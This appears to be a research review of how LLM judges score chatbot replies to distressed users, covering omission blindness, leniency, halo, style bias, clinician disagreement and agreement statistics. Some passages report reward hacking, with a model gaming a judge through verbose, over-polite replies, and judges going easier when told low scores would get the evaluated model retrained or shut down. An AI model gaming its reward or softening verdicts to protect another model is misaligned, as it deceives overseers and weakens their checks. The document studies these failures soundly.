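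We would expect these errors from a judge that rewards avoidance. But Cai and colleagues were looking specifically for reasons the judge was too lenient, and they don't report how often each error occurred. The judge also detected many omissions. It didn't give the girl's chatbot the point for exploring her concerns, and in a wider test it gave GPT-4o, the same model as the judge, that point in only 19% of conversations. It gave GPT-4o the point for empathy in 90%, so a warm tone didn't automatically earn credit for asking questions.

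*EmplifAI* has some evidence of a different kind of avoidance, from the dialogues on which the judge and people disagreed most. The judge gave full marks to polite replies with positive reframing and constructive suggestions. People marked down some of the same replies for moving on to solutions without recognising the patient's distress. In one case, o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. Practical advice can fail to address a user's feelings, just as changing the subject can, but a few extreme cases don't show how common this is.

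A judge may also overlook avoidance because it misses what the user meant. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compared a judge's labels with an expert's on 30 replies in scenarios involving distressed teenagers. The labels matched on 77% of the replies, and most disagreements arose where the expert had inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording. If a judge reads a veiled hint literally, a reply that ignores the hint will look complete to the judge.

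*Lost in Delusion* is the strongest evidence that judges can recognise an omission. When self-harm was part of a delusion, some chatbots responded supportively, and even described it as meaningful, without directing the user to help. The rubric had a separate item for whether each reply directed the user to help, and the judge's agreement with people on that item was 0.82. Because the item was separate, the judge didn't have to weigh the omission against the reply's warmth, as it would when giving one overall score.

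## Why would a judge prefer the smooth reply?

A judge might score an avoidant reply too highly for at least six reasons. Researchers have tested most of them, but usually on medical notes, essays, code or factual questions, so applying the results to conversations with difficult users is mostly inference.

### Omissions are hard to notice

The fault in an avoidant reply is what it leaves out, so every sentence in it may be correct. Language models are much better at finding what a text contains than what it lacks. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. In one version, a student recites a poem from memory and the model has to list the forgotten lines. The best model averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the researchers inserted lines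 instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2%, and almost 100% on poems.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to look up relevant earlier text, because a missing line leaves nothing to look up. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

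The best experiment on judges comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes about the same consultation. One note was complete, and the other either lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. The judge read the transcript and scored each note, and the researchers measured how often the flawed note scored lower, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

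Asking the judges to check for completeness didn't help much. Two designs with that instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete ones. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. This is what we would expect if judges miss omissions because an omission leaves no text in the note to flag.

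People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The comparison is rough because the physicians had a different task.

The link between omission blindness and avoidance is an inference, and it may be weaker in conversations than in notes. A note could omit any of the dozens of facts in a consultation, but a user who says "this is pointless" has stated the difficulty outright, so a judge may more easily notice when a reply ignores it. Judges also agreed well with people in *Lost in Delusion* when the rubric specifically covered whether a reply directed the user to help. Omission blindness should therefore matter most when the rubric doesn't name what is missing.

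In the medical experiment, the best of the eight designs did little better than chance (0.53) when a second mention of the removed fact remained elsewhere in the note, compared with 0.69 when the fact was gone completely. An avoidant reply can similarly mention the user's problem without addressing it. It might say "I know things have been hard" and then move on, and a judge could mistake that mention for an answer.

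### Some judges approve too much of everything

Judges also approve work with visible errors, not just work that leaves something out. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 models could check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which included wrong suggestions and comments on code that didn't exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, at 53.5%, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback. Most of these judges approved too readily, which would help avoidant replies along with other bad ones.

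LLM judges aren't always lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 11 of 12 judges gave Brazilian student essays lower scores than human graders had. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that more detailed prompts made judges stricter, while more reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, all of the four judges except ChatGPT missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies. Such counts depend partly on how many violations the test contains.

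Judges also seem to handle explicit harm better than subtly unsafe advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o mini's replies to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm, and to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions about people. The researchers translated the replies into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On safety, the coefficients for each judge's agreement with itself ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for the overtly harmful requests, but none was above 0.58 for the other requests.

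This is weak evidence about avoidance, because the study measured consistency and had no correct answers to compare with. GPT-4o mini also answered most of the violent requests with a refusal or a standard disclaimer, so the judges may just have been recognising refusals. Some of the low coefficients also come from lopsided labels. One judge, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict on advice across languages 98.7% of the time, but its coefficient was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every response the same verdict.

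### The average can hide the fault

Even a judge that notices avoidance can give the avoidant reply a better total score. Suppose a user hints at suicide, and a judge scores a warm reply that ignores the hint and a plainer reply that asks about it. The scores below are invented.

| Criterion | Avoidant reply | Engaged reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5 | 4 |
| Empathy | 5 | 3 |
| Safety | 5 | 4 |
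| Relevance | 4 | 4 |
| **Mean of these four** | **4.75** | **3.75** |
| Addresses the risk | 1 | 5 |
| **Mean of all five** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

The avoidant reply scores a full point higher on the first four criteria. Adding a fifth criterion for the risk only produces a tie, even though the two replies differ on it almost as much as possible. If the rubric instead makes addressing the risk a condition for passing, only the engaged reply passes.

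A larger weight would also work. If $w$ is the weight of the new criterion and each of the others has weight 1, the engaged reply wins when

$$\frac{15 + 5w}{4 + w} > \frac{19 + w}{4 + w}, \quad \text{which means } w > 1.$$

In general, $w$ must exceed $D/d$, where $D$ is the avoidant reply's total lead on the other criteria and $d$ is the engaged reply's lead on the new one. Here both are 4. If the rubric also scored politeness and calmness, and the avoidant reply led by two points on each, $D$ would rise to 8 and the new criterion would need a weight above 2. Each extra criterion for pleasantness makes the substance criterion count for less. This is a concern with the *PsychEval* scale, which has several items on tone.

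The arithmetic is certain, but how often real judges produce scores like these is unknown. In the medical study, one rule for combining scores did discard useful information from the judge. The method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, which made it useless. Yet the coverage scores it was based on reached 0.82 on omissions, far better than the eight simpler designs. So a rubric can also fail by having too many conditions for passing.

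### One good impression can raise every score

The example assumes that the judge gives the avoidant reply a 1 for addressing the risk. A warm tone might raise that score too. If that score rose to 3, the avoidant reply would average 4.4 and win again, and it could also pass a condition requiring a 3.

Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences scores that should be separate. A judge that gives all its scores in one answer seems especially prone to it, because it generates each score from text that includes the earlier ones.

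Sunkavalli measured halo in the essay graders by removing the effects of each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, then checking whether what remained of a judge's scores for different criteria still rose and fell together. A correlation of 0 means no halo. The 12 judges averaged 0.26 on the Brazilian essays. When six cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

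Trained human graders show halo as well. On one set of English essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, and the human figures were 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human figures were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the comparison as unresolved because the human figures were much lower under a different calculation. But if people show as much halo as judges do, halo alone can't explain why judges would favour avoidance more than people do. Judges would also have to rate warmth more highly than people do.

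Other evidence suggests that halo affects some criteria more than others. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that its scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly moved together, while safety scores moved almost independently. This isn't proof of halo, since good answers may really be both correct and well written, and safety may have been an exception only because few of the replies raised a safety question. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found more direct evidence that judges tended to give similar scores across criteria even when a reply was objectively weaker on some of them.

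None of these studies varied the warmth of a reply to a distressed user and measured the effect on its other scores. The closest evidence is from Cai and colleagues' study, where a warm tone seemed to earn credit for some missing questions, but far from all.

### Judges like length, polish and familiar writing

Researchers usually test for a stylistic bias by changing only the style of an answer. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for several of the 12 biases they studied. For example, they had a language model lengthen one of two answers without adding substance, or rewrite it in a frustrated tone. If the judge then changed its verdict, the style must have affected it. To test self-preference, they instead compared the scores models gave their own answers with the scores other models gave those answers.

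Newer tests still find such biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds and found that many of them severely affected most judges. Even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

However, a good rubric can remove some of these biases. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges who marked exam answers against a rubric recovered from the exam did not favor longer answers or answers from their own model family. Without the rubric, they gave higher scores and disagreed more. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer, and there is no official answer to "nobody would miss me". Judging conversations with distressed users is therefore closer to grading without the rubric, which the judges did badly.

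These biases would help an avoidant reply only if it were longer or more polished than the engaged one. That seems likely in some cases. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is a short, stark question, and a judge biased toward length would prefer three paragraphs of reassurance. But the engaged reply can also be the longer one, since avoidant replies can be curt, as many refusals are.

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to demonstrating a link when they measured a preference for vague answers, though not with distressed users. *EMPA* (2026), a test of empathy over many turns, claims more broadly that judges can give too much credit for fluency, but doesn't test this.

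Polish can sway people too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

### Safety training may make caution look like quality

Companies train chatbots to decline dangerous requests and add warnings, and then use the same models as judges. Pasch suggests that moderation bias may arise because the models have learned to associate caution with good replies. A direct test would compare one model's judgments of the same replies before and after its safety training.

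The available evidence is less direct. Judges in the experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant preferred replies with an added apology, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) puts the largest such effect at 98%. This shows that cautious wording sways judges, but not that safety training is the reason. Judges could have learned the same association from ordinary text.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a clearer sign when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies in regulated fields unsafe, on the grounds that it isn't safe for a language model to give such advice. A judge that follows that rule would presumably prefer a chatbot that declined to help. The other five judges didn't follow it, so if the effect comes from safety training, it depends on which company did the training.

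Safety systems can also distort an evaluation by preventing the judge from scoring some replies. *UDHRBench* reports that an internal filter in a model called Fanar disproportionately blocked it from assessing replies that violated human rights. Suppose 90 conversations deserve a 4 and 10 deserve a 1, so the true average is 3.7. If a filter blocks eight of the bad ones, the average of the rest is 3.9. Conversations about suicide or abuse seem likely to trigger such filters, and an evaluator who silently drops the unscored conversations would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

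But caution sometimes means addressing the problem. Companies also train chatbots to recommend crisis lines, and a judge with that training may penalise a reply that ignores a hint at suicide. Safety training is more likely to favour avoidance where the cautious reply says nothing of substance, as with medical or legal questions.

### The judge doesn't know enough about the user

A judge can't penalise a reply for ignoring information the judge doesn't have. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how much this matters. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money, such as how to get in shape for a big event. The judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular user. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote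 the profiles.

The table shows the range of average scores across the three chatbots.

| Topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Money | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |

For highly vulnerable users, the safety score for the same advice fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it rose slightly, so the profiles didn't simply make the judge harsher. In the paper's example, advice on cutting calories could suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

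In a second experiment, the users' questions included up to five facts about themselves, so the chatbots could adapt their answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users were most likely to mention.

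This study used a single LLM judge as its "evaluators", and nobody checked its scores against experts. We therefore know that the profiles changed the scores, but not whether the lower scores were right. A judge might mark down almost any advice once it reads that the user is poor, ill and isolated.

The replies weren't avoidant, either. In the first experiment, the chatbots hadn't seen the profiles, so they couldn't have avoided what was in them. But a judge that sees only part of a conversation has the same problem, and it can miss avoidance as a result. If a user mentions in the second message that they have stopped taking their medication, and the judge sees only the last few turns, a cheerful reply about weekend plans will look fine. The judges in *Lost in Delusion* and *When Clients Stop Following* both had this kind of partial view.

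More context doesn't always improve a judge's scoring. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues told three judges that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model under evaluation. The judges became more lenient toward the same replies. In the worst case, the share they marked as unsafe fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. When judges wrote out their reasoning, they never mentioned the warning, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the problem. A judge needs information about the user, but its prompt should probably leave out how the verdict will affect the chatbot.

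### When the scores become a training reward

When an LLM judge supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, one common method compares each reply's score $r_i$ with the average for a group of $G$ replies to the same message:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the group is the two replies from the scoring example. With four criteria, the avoidant reply gets 4.75 − 4.25 = +0.5 and the engaged one gets −0.5, so the chatbot learns to avoid addressing the risk. With five equally weighted criteria, both get 0, and the chatbot learns nothing from the pair. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and passing requires addressing the risk, the engaged reply gets +0.5.

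A judge that scored both replies half a point too low or a quarter of a point too high would produce the same values of $A_i$. Uniform leniency therefore does little harm in this kind of training, unless so many replies reach the top of the scale that their scores no longer differ.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) show in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* how far a chatbot can drift when it trains on a judge's scores. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A second copy of the model acted as the judge, comparing each prediction with the person's real reply and scoring it for similar meaning and completeness, out of a total of 2.

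The judge's scores climbed throughout training, to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the model wrote out its reasoning first, but the model's predictions got worse. Two people compared 100 of its replies with the real ones and never preferred the model's. Before training, the model had won 36.5% of such comparisons. A version trained directly on the real replies, without a judge, won 49.75%, about as well as a perfect imitation could do.

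This is reward hacking, because the model raised its score without doing the task better. Its replies became long and over-accommodating, with repeated affirmations, excessive politeness and needless questions. Penalising length only led to other tricks. Neither of the judge's criteria mentioned politeness, although a criterion for completeness does encourage a model to say more.

The result resembles the smooth style that worries critics of LLM judges, but the conversations were ordinary small talk, and nobody checked whether the model had begun to avoid difficult subjects. The judge was also a very small model. Gandhi and colleagues chose the two criteria because judges' scores for them correlated with human ratings at above 0.5. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, the correlation was only about 0.35 on a reply's intention and style, which probably matter more with a difficult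 user.

Lack of context can also cause reward hacking. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company NatureSelect trained a companion chatbot with a reward model that distinguishes human replies from machine-written ones. When the reward model learned from replies without the preceding conversation, it relied on style, and the chatbot produced text that sounded human but didn't make sense in context. The developers then added examples in which they had swapped the user's last message for one from another conversation, so that the reward model had to check whether the reply fitted. An avoidant reply often fits almost any message, which suggests that the same method could help a judge recognise one.

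A better judge might make this mistake less often. The tricks that raised the small judge's scores in the dialogue experiment worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. But Gandhi and colleagues didn't train against that model because of its cost, so we don't know whether the chatbot would have found other ways to get high scores from it.

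## Whose ratings should a judge be checked against?

Researchers should test whether a judge rewards avoidance mainly by comparing its ratings with those of clinicians who answer specific questions about each reply. Users and crowd workers (people paid to do short tasks online) can report whether a reply feels supportive. But they often like replies that are merely pleasing, and a judge that favors the same replies will match their ratings. Clinicians are better able to notice what a reply leaves out, although they sometimes disagree about what makes a reply safe.

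### What each group can see

| Raters | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users rating their own conversations | What they meant, how the reply felt, whether they would come back | Questions the reply should have asked, effects that appear later |
| Crowd workers | How a reply strikes an ordinary reader | Hints of risk, what the user meant |
| Clinicians | Signs of risk, missing questions, poor technique | How the reply felt, anything about the user that isn't in the transcript |
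| People who have had the condition | What a veiled remark can mean, which replies feel like a brush-off | How others with the condition would react, faults that take training to recognise |

None of the studies below compares all four groups, so parts of the table are inference.

People with experience of a condition are the least studied of the four. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse. The researchers turned the answers into short case descriptions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet assess the risk in each. They used each participant's own rating of how serious the risk had been as the benchmark, because they wanted to know whether the models understood the situation as the person had, and because even structured clinical judgment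 predicts suicide only modestly well.

In a second study, most people surveyed found the models' replies to their own cases accurate, empathic and useful. Without clinicians' ratings of the same replies, we can't tell whether the replies were good or the participants were generous. The survey also excluded anyone in a current crisis, and people may judge a reply differently once the danger has passed.

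### Judges come closer to experts than crowd workers do

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowd workers and LLM judges on 200 conversations in which one side shares a problem and the other offers support. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets:

- Empathetic Dialogues, short chats between crowd workers about an emotional situation
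- EPITOME, posts from mental health forums on Reddit, each with one reply
- Perceived Empathy, personal situations that people described aloud, each with one written reply
- Lend an Ear, four-minute chats in which a participant supports a partner with a problem at work

Each dataset has its own framework, or set of rating questions, and the four frameworks contain 21 questions in total. The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar, who all co-wrote the paper. The paper doesn't describe any of them as a clinician.

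The median agreement coefficient between two experts was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, had a median of 0.60 with the experts' middle rating, and the crowd workers had 0.33. The judge agreed with the experts more than the crowd workers did on 18 of the 21 questions. The table shows some of the questions most relevant to avoidance.

| What the question asks about | Two experts (median) | Judge and experts | Crowd and experts |
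|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's experiences (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are generally reliable where experts are. Across the questions, the judge's agreement with the experts correlated at 0.67 with the experts' agreement with one another. But there were exceptions. The judge was very good at recognising questions that draw a person out, which an avoidant reply often lacks, but poor at recognising dismissiveness, even though the experts agreed moderately well on it.

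The comparison slightly favors the judge. The middle of three experts' ratings has less random error than one expert's rating, so it is easier to agree with. The judge's prompt also included three expert-scored examples for each dataset.

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They also missed some brush-offs. When one supporter's reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. In another conversation, the supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts called this a weak attempt at exploring the problem because it passed the work of support to someone else, but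 the crowd worker gave it the top rating.

Averaging several crowd workers didn't close the gap with the experts, and neither did an hour's training for the EPITOME raters. But crowd workers were closer than experts to the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the median coefficient with those people's ratings was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers and the people asking for support were both rating generously. It's also possible that the experts misjudged how the replies felt, in which case a judge that matches them would make the same mistake.

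### People can share the judge's taste

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that users like sycophantic replies, which flatter them or agree with them too readily. The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that GPT-4o rewrote its own affirming replies as disapproving ones in the same style, so tone is unlikely to explain the results. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat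 their actions as either justified or unjustified.

Participants rated the quality of the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, participants were also 13% more likely to say they would use the affirming model again, and they trusted it more. Yet the affirming replies left participants 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The affirming replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often, but participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair".

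These experiments don't directly show that users prefer avoidance. They had no neutral condition, so some participants may just have disliked being told they were wrong. An affirming reply can also address the conflict in detail. The refusal experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* tested something closer to avoidance, and people preferred a vague answer to an open refusal. In both cases, a reply could please people while leaving out something that mattered.

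Crowd workers can miss this kind of fault even when a rubric asks about it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts, once with no special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. They measured nine behaviours, grouped into soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's view of events or of who was to blame. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend endorsed the user's view more and offered other views less, while the therapist did the opposite.

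Ninety-four crowd workers then rated some of the replies and gave the three versions nearly the same helpfulness score, between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4. Their majority vote caught only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both found. Two LLM judges using the same nine-part rubric agreed fairly well with the trained raters' average, with coefficients of 0.63 and 0.65 for endorsement. So when the rubric names the behaviour, LLM judges don't necessarily miss what the crowd misses. A reply rated as endorsing the user isn't necessarily wrong, because endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user badly.

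Checking a judge against users' ratings can't reveal a preference that the judge and the users share. Suppose users give a warm, avoidant reply a 6 out of 7 and an engaged reply a 5, while clinicians give the same replies a 2 and a 5. A judge that gives the replies a 6 and a 5 agrees perfectly with the users. Only the comparison with clinicians shows that it ranked the replies in the wrong order.

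### Psychiatrists disagree about safety

Clinicians sometimes disagree, so their ratings don't always settle the matter. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practised rating together for 90 minutes, then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales.

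Agreement coefficients for single raters ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening". By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most over replies about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least over replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference was modest, with scores deviating by an average of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD.

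In interviews, each psychiatrist described a different approach:

- Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and didn't penalise missed chances to engage more deeply.
- Psychiatrist B asked whether the reply would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat.
- Psychiatrist C stressed that a chatbot can't know a user's culture or circumstances, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply stated that it came from an AI and not a professional.

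A warm reply that sidesteps a complaint may do no direct harm, so psychiatrist A would probably let it pass, while psychiatrist B might mark it down. How lenient a judge appears towards avoidance could therefore depend on which psychiatrist's ratings it is checked against.

### Carelessness, vague questions or clinical schools?

Raters can disagree because someone was tired or misread a reply, because the question was vague, or because they hold different views about good care. Careless errors should make some ratings too high and others too low, and should change if the same person rates the reply again. Disagreements between clinical schools of thought should be stable, follow a rule that the rater can state, and appear mainly on questions where that rule matters.

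The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries fit the second pattern. C gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. C's demand for an explicit disclaimer explains this gap, which is too regular to be the result of carelessness. Jafari and colleagues add that raters' views on whether AI should offer mental health support at all probably influenced their scores.

We can be less sure that the disagreement on the other scales also reflects clinical schools, because each approach had only one representative, and we can't separate a school's influence from a personal habit of scoring high or low. Nobody rated the same reply twice, a check that would have revealed careless errors. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales. Its description of the rubric makes 5 the best score on every scale, which would mean that C, with averages of over 4.7, saw the least danger,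 but its analysis treats those averages as a sign that C saw the most.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve these disagreements, and warn that it could pressure raters to conform. They seem right about disagreements over what a chatbot owes its users. But "boundaries" combined at least two facts that raters could have checked separately: whether the reply said it came from an AI, and whether it recommended professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, and a developer could then openly decide how much weight to give it.

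Other studies also suggest that the choice of raters matters. In *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (2024), three experts rated the same 100 replies from 1 to 10. Their averages were close for empowering users to manage their health (8.0, 7.5 and 7.9) but far apart for consistency in critical situations (7.2, 5.0 and 1.6). Clinicians can agree, though, even about suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports relatively low agreement among clinicians in the first round of VERA-MH, but agreement reached 0.77 in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*.

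### Choosing and training the raters

A clinical licence alone doesn't qualify someone to rate every kind of conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with distressed adolescents, required a licence and direct experience of treating that age group. From over 100 applicants, it interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial in which they wrote scenarios and reviewed one another's. Five more clinicians came from earlier collaborations. The 12 had worked in schools, hospitals, community services and private practice, which makes it less likely that one clinical approach will dominate.

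Training should teach raters to read the rubric the same way. Communications researchers usually have raters practise until they reach a set level of agreement, and Kumar and colleagues cite a coefficient of 0.73 for trained raters of supportive conversations. The experts in their own study had little training, so they probably agreed less than they could have. A sensible procedure is to practise on examples that won't be in the test, discuss disagreements about what the rubric's words mean, and then rate alone. Having raters rescore a few replies some weeks later would reveal careless errors.

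It also helps to ask each clinician to describe their approach before they start, as Jafari and colleagues recommend. The descriptions could help explain why clinicians disagree on the second step of the three-step test for avoidance, whether the reply needed to deal with the difficulty now. Disagreement on the third step, whether any words in the reply did deal with it, more likely comes from carelessness or unclear instructions.

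### How many raters does each reply need?

The number depends on how well single raters agree. If two raters typically agree with a coefficient of $\rho$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For active listening, $\rho$ was 0.295, so the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.56. Reaching 0.75, which is excellent by the same rule of thumb, would take eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. If single raters agreed at 0.60, two would be enough. Three raters per reply is a reasonable start, and if their agreement is poor, rewriting the question will usually be cheaper than hiring more clinicians.

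A larger panel makes the average rating more stable, but it doesn't settle a dispute between clinical schools, and the average still depends on how many members of each school are on the panel. Suppose five clinicians give one reply scores of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and another reply scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Both average 3.2, but the clinicians are divided over the first and nearly unanimous about the second. A judge that scores both replies 3 looks equally accurate on both when it is checked against the average.

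Researchers should therefore keep every rating and report how closely the judge agrees with each clinician and with their average. If it agrees closely with A but poorly with B, it may be applying a standard that lets harmless-looking avoidance pass. Once the chatbot is in use, replies that clinicians rate differently are also good candidates for human review, as Jafari and colleagues suggest.

### How much agreement to expect from a judge

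Agreement among experts shows how much agreement to expect from a judge on each question. If experts agree at 0.75 and the judge reaches only 0.40 with them, the judge needs to be improved. When the experts themselves reach only 0.30, the first step is to revise the question. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's correlation with human labels can look artificially high when those labels are very uncertain.

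Judges and human raters have to be compared against the same standard. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the two trained raters agreed with each other at only 0.40 on endorsement, while the judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the raters' average. Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the judges outperformed the raters, because averaging removes some of each person's error. With three or more experts, researchers can leave out one at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the rest.

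## How is agreement with human raters measured, and what can a good figure hide?

A judge can agree with experts on more than 80% of replies and still miss most of the avoidance. This happens when avoidance is uncommon, because most of the agreement then comes from replies that are easy to judge. The usual statistics each measure something different, and each can look good while the judge fails to detect avoidance.

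| Measure | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How often do the judge and the experts give the same verdict? | Agreement by chance, failure on a rare fault |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does the agreement between two raters exceed chance? | Whether the errors are lenient or harsh |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, for any number of raters, missing ratings or ordered scales | Whether the errors are lenient or harsh |
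| Rank correlation | Do they put the replies in the same order? | Leniency |
| Intraclass correlation for consistency, ICC(C,1) | Do their scores rise and fall together by similar amounts? | A constant gap between their scores |
| Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, ICC(A,1) | Do they give the same scores? | Whether a low figure comes from leniency or from erratic scoring |
| Signed bias | Does the judge score higher or lower on average? | Errors that cancel out |

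### One judge and 200 replies

Suppose experts read 200 replies to difficult users and find 40 of them avoidant. A judge then passes or fails the same replies.

| Experts' verdict | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| Avoidant | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The judge and the experts agree on 165 replies, or 82.5%. But a judge that passed every reply would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

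$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The experts pass 80% of replies and the judge passes 92.5%, so by chance they would both pass 74% and both fail 1.5%. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 0.755, and kappa is 0.07/0.245, or about 0.29. Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. Here alpha is 0.26.

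Both coefficients are useful warnings, but neither shows which kind of error the judge makes. The judge passes 97% of the good replies but catches only 25% of the avoidant ones. These two rates describe its errors directly, while percentage agreement also depends on the share of avoidant replies in the test set. At these rates, the judge would agree with experts on 93% of replies if 5% were avoidant, and on 61% if half were.

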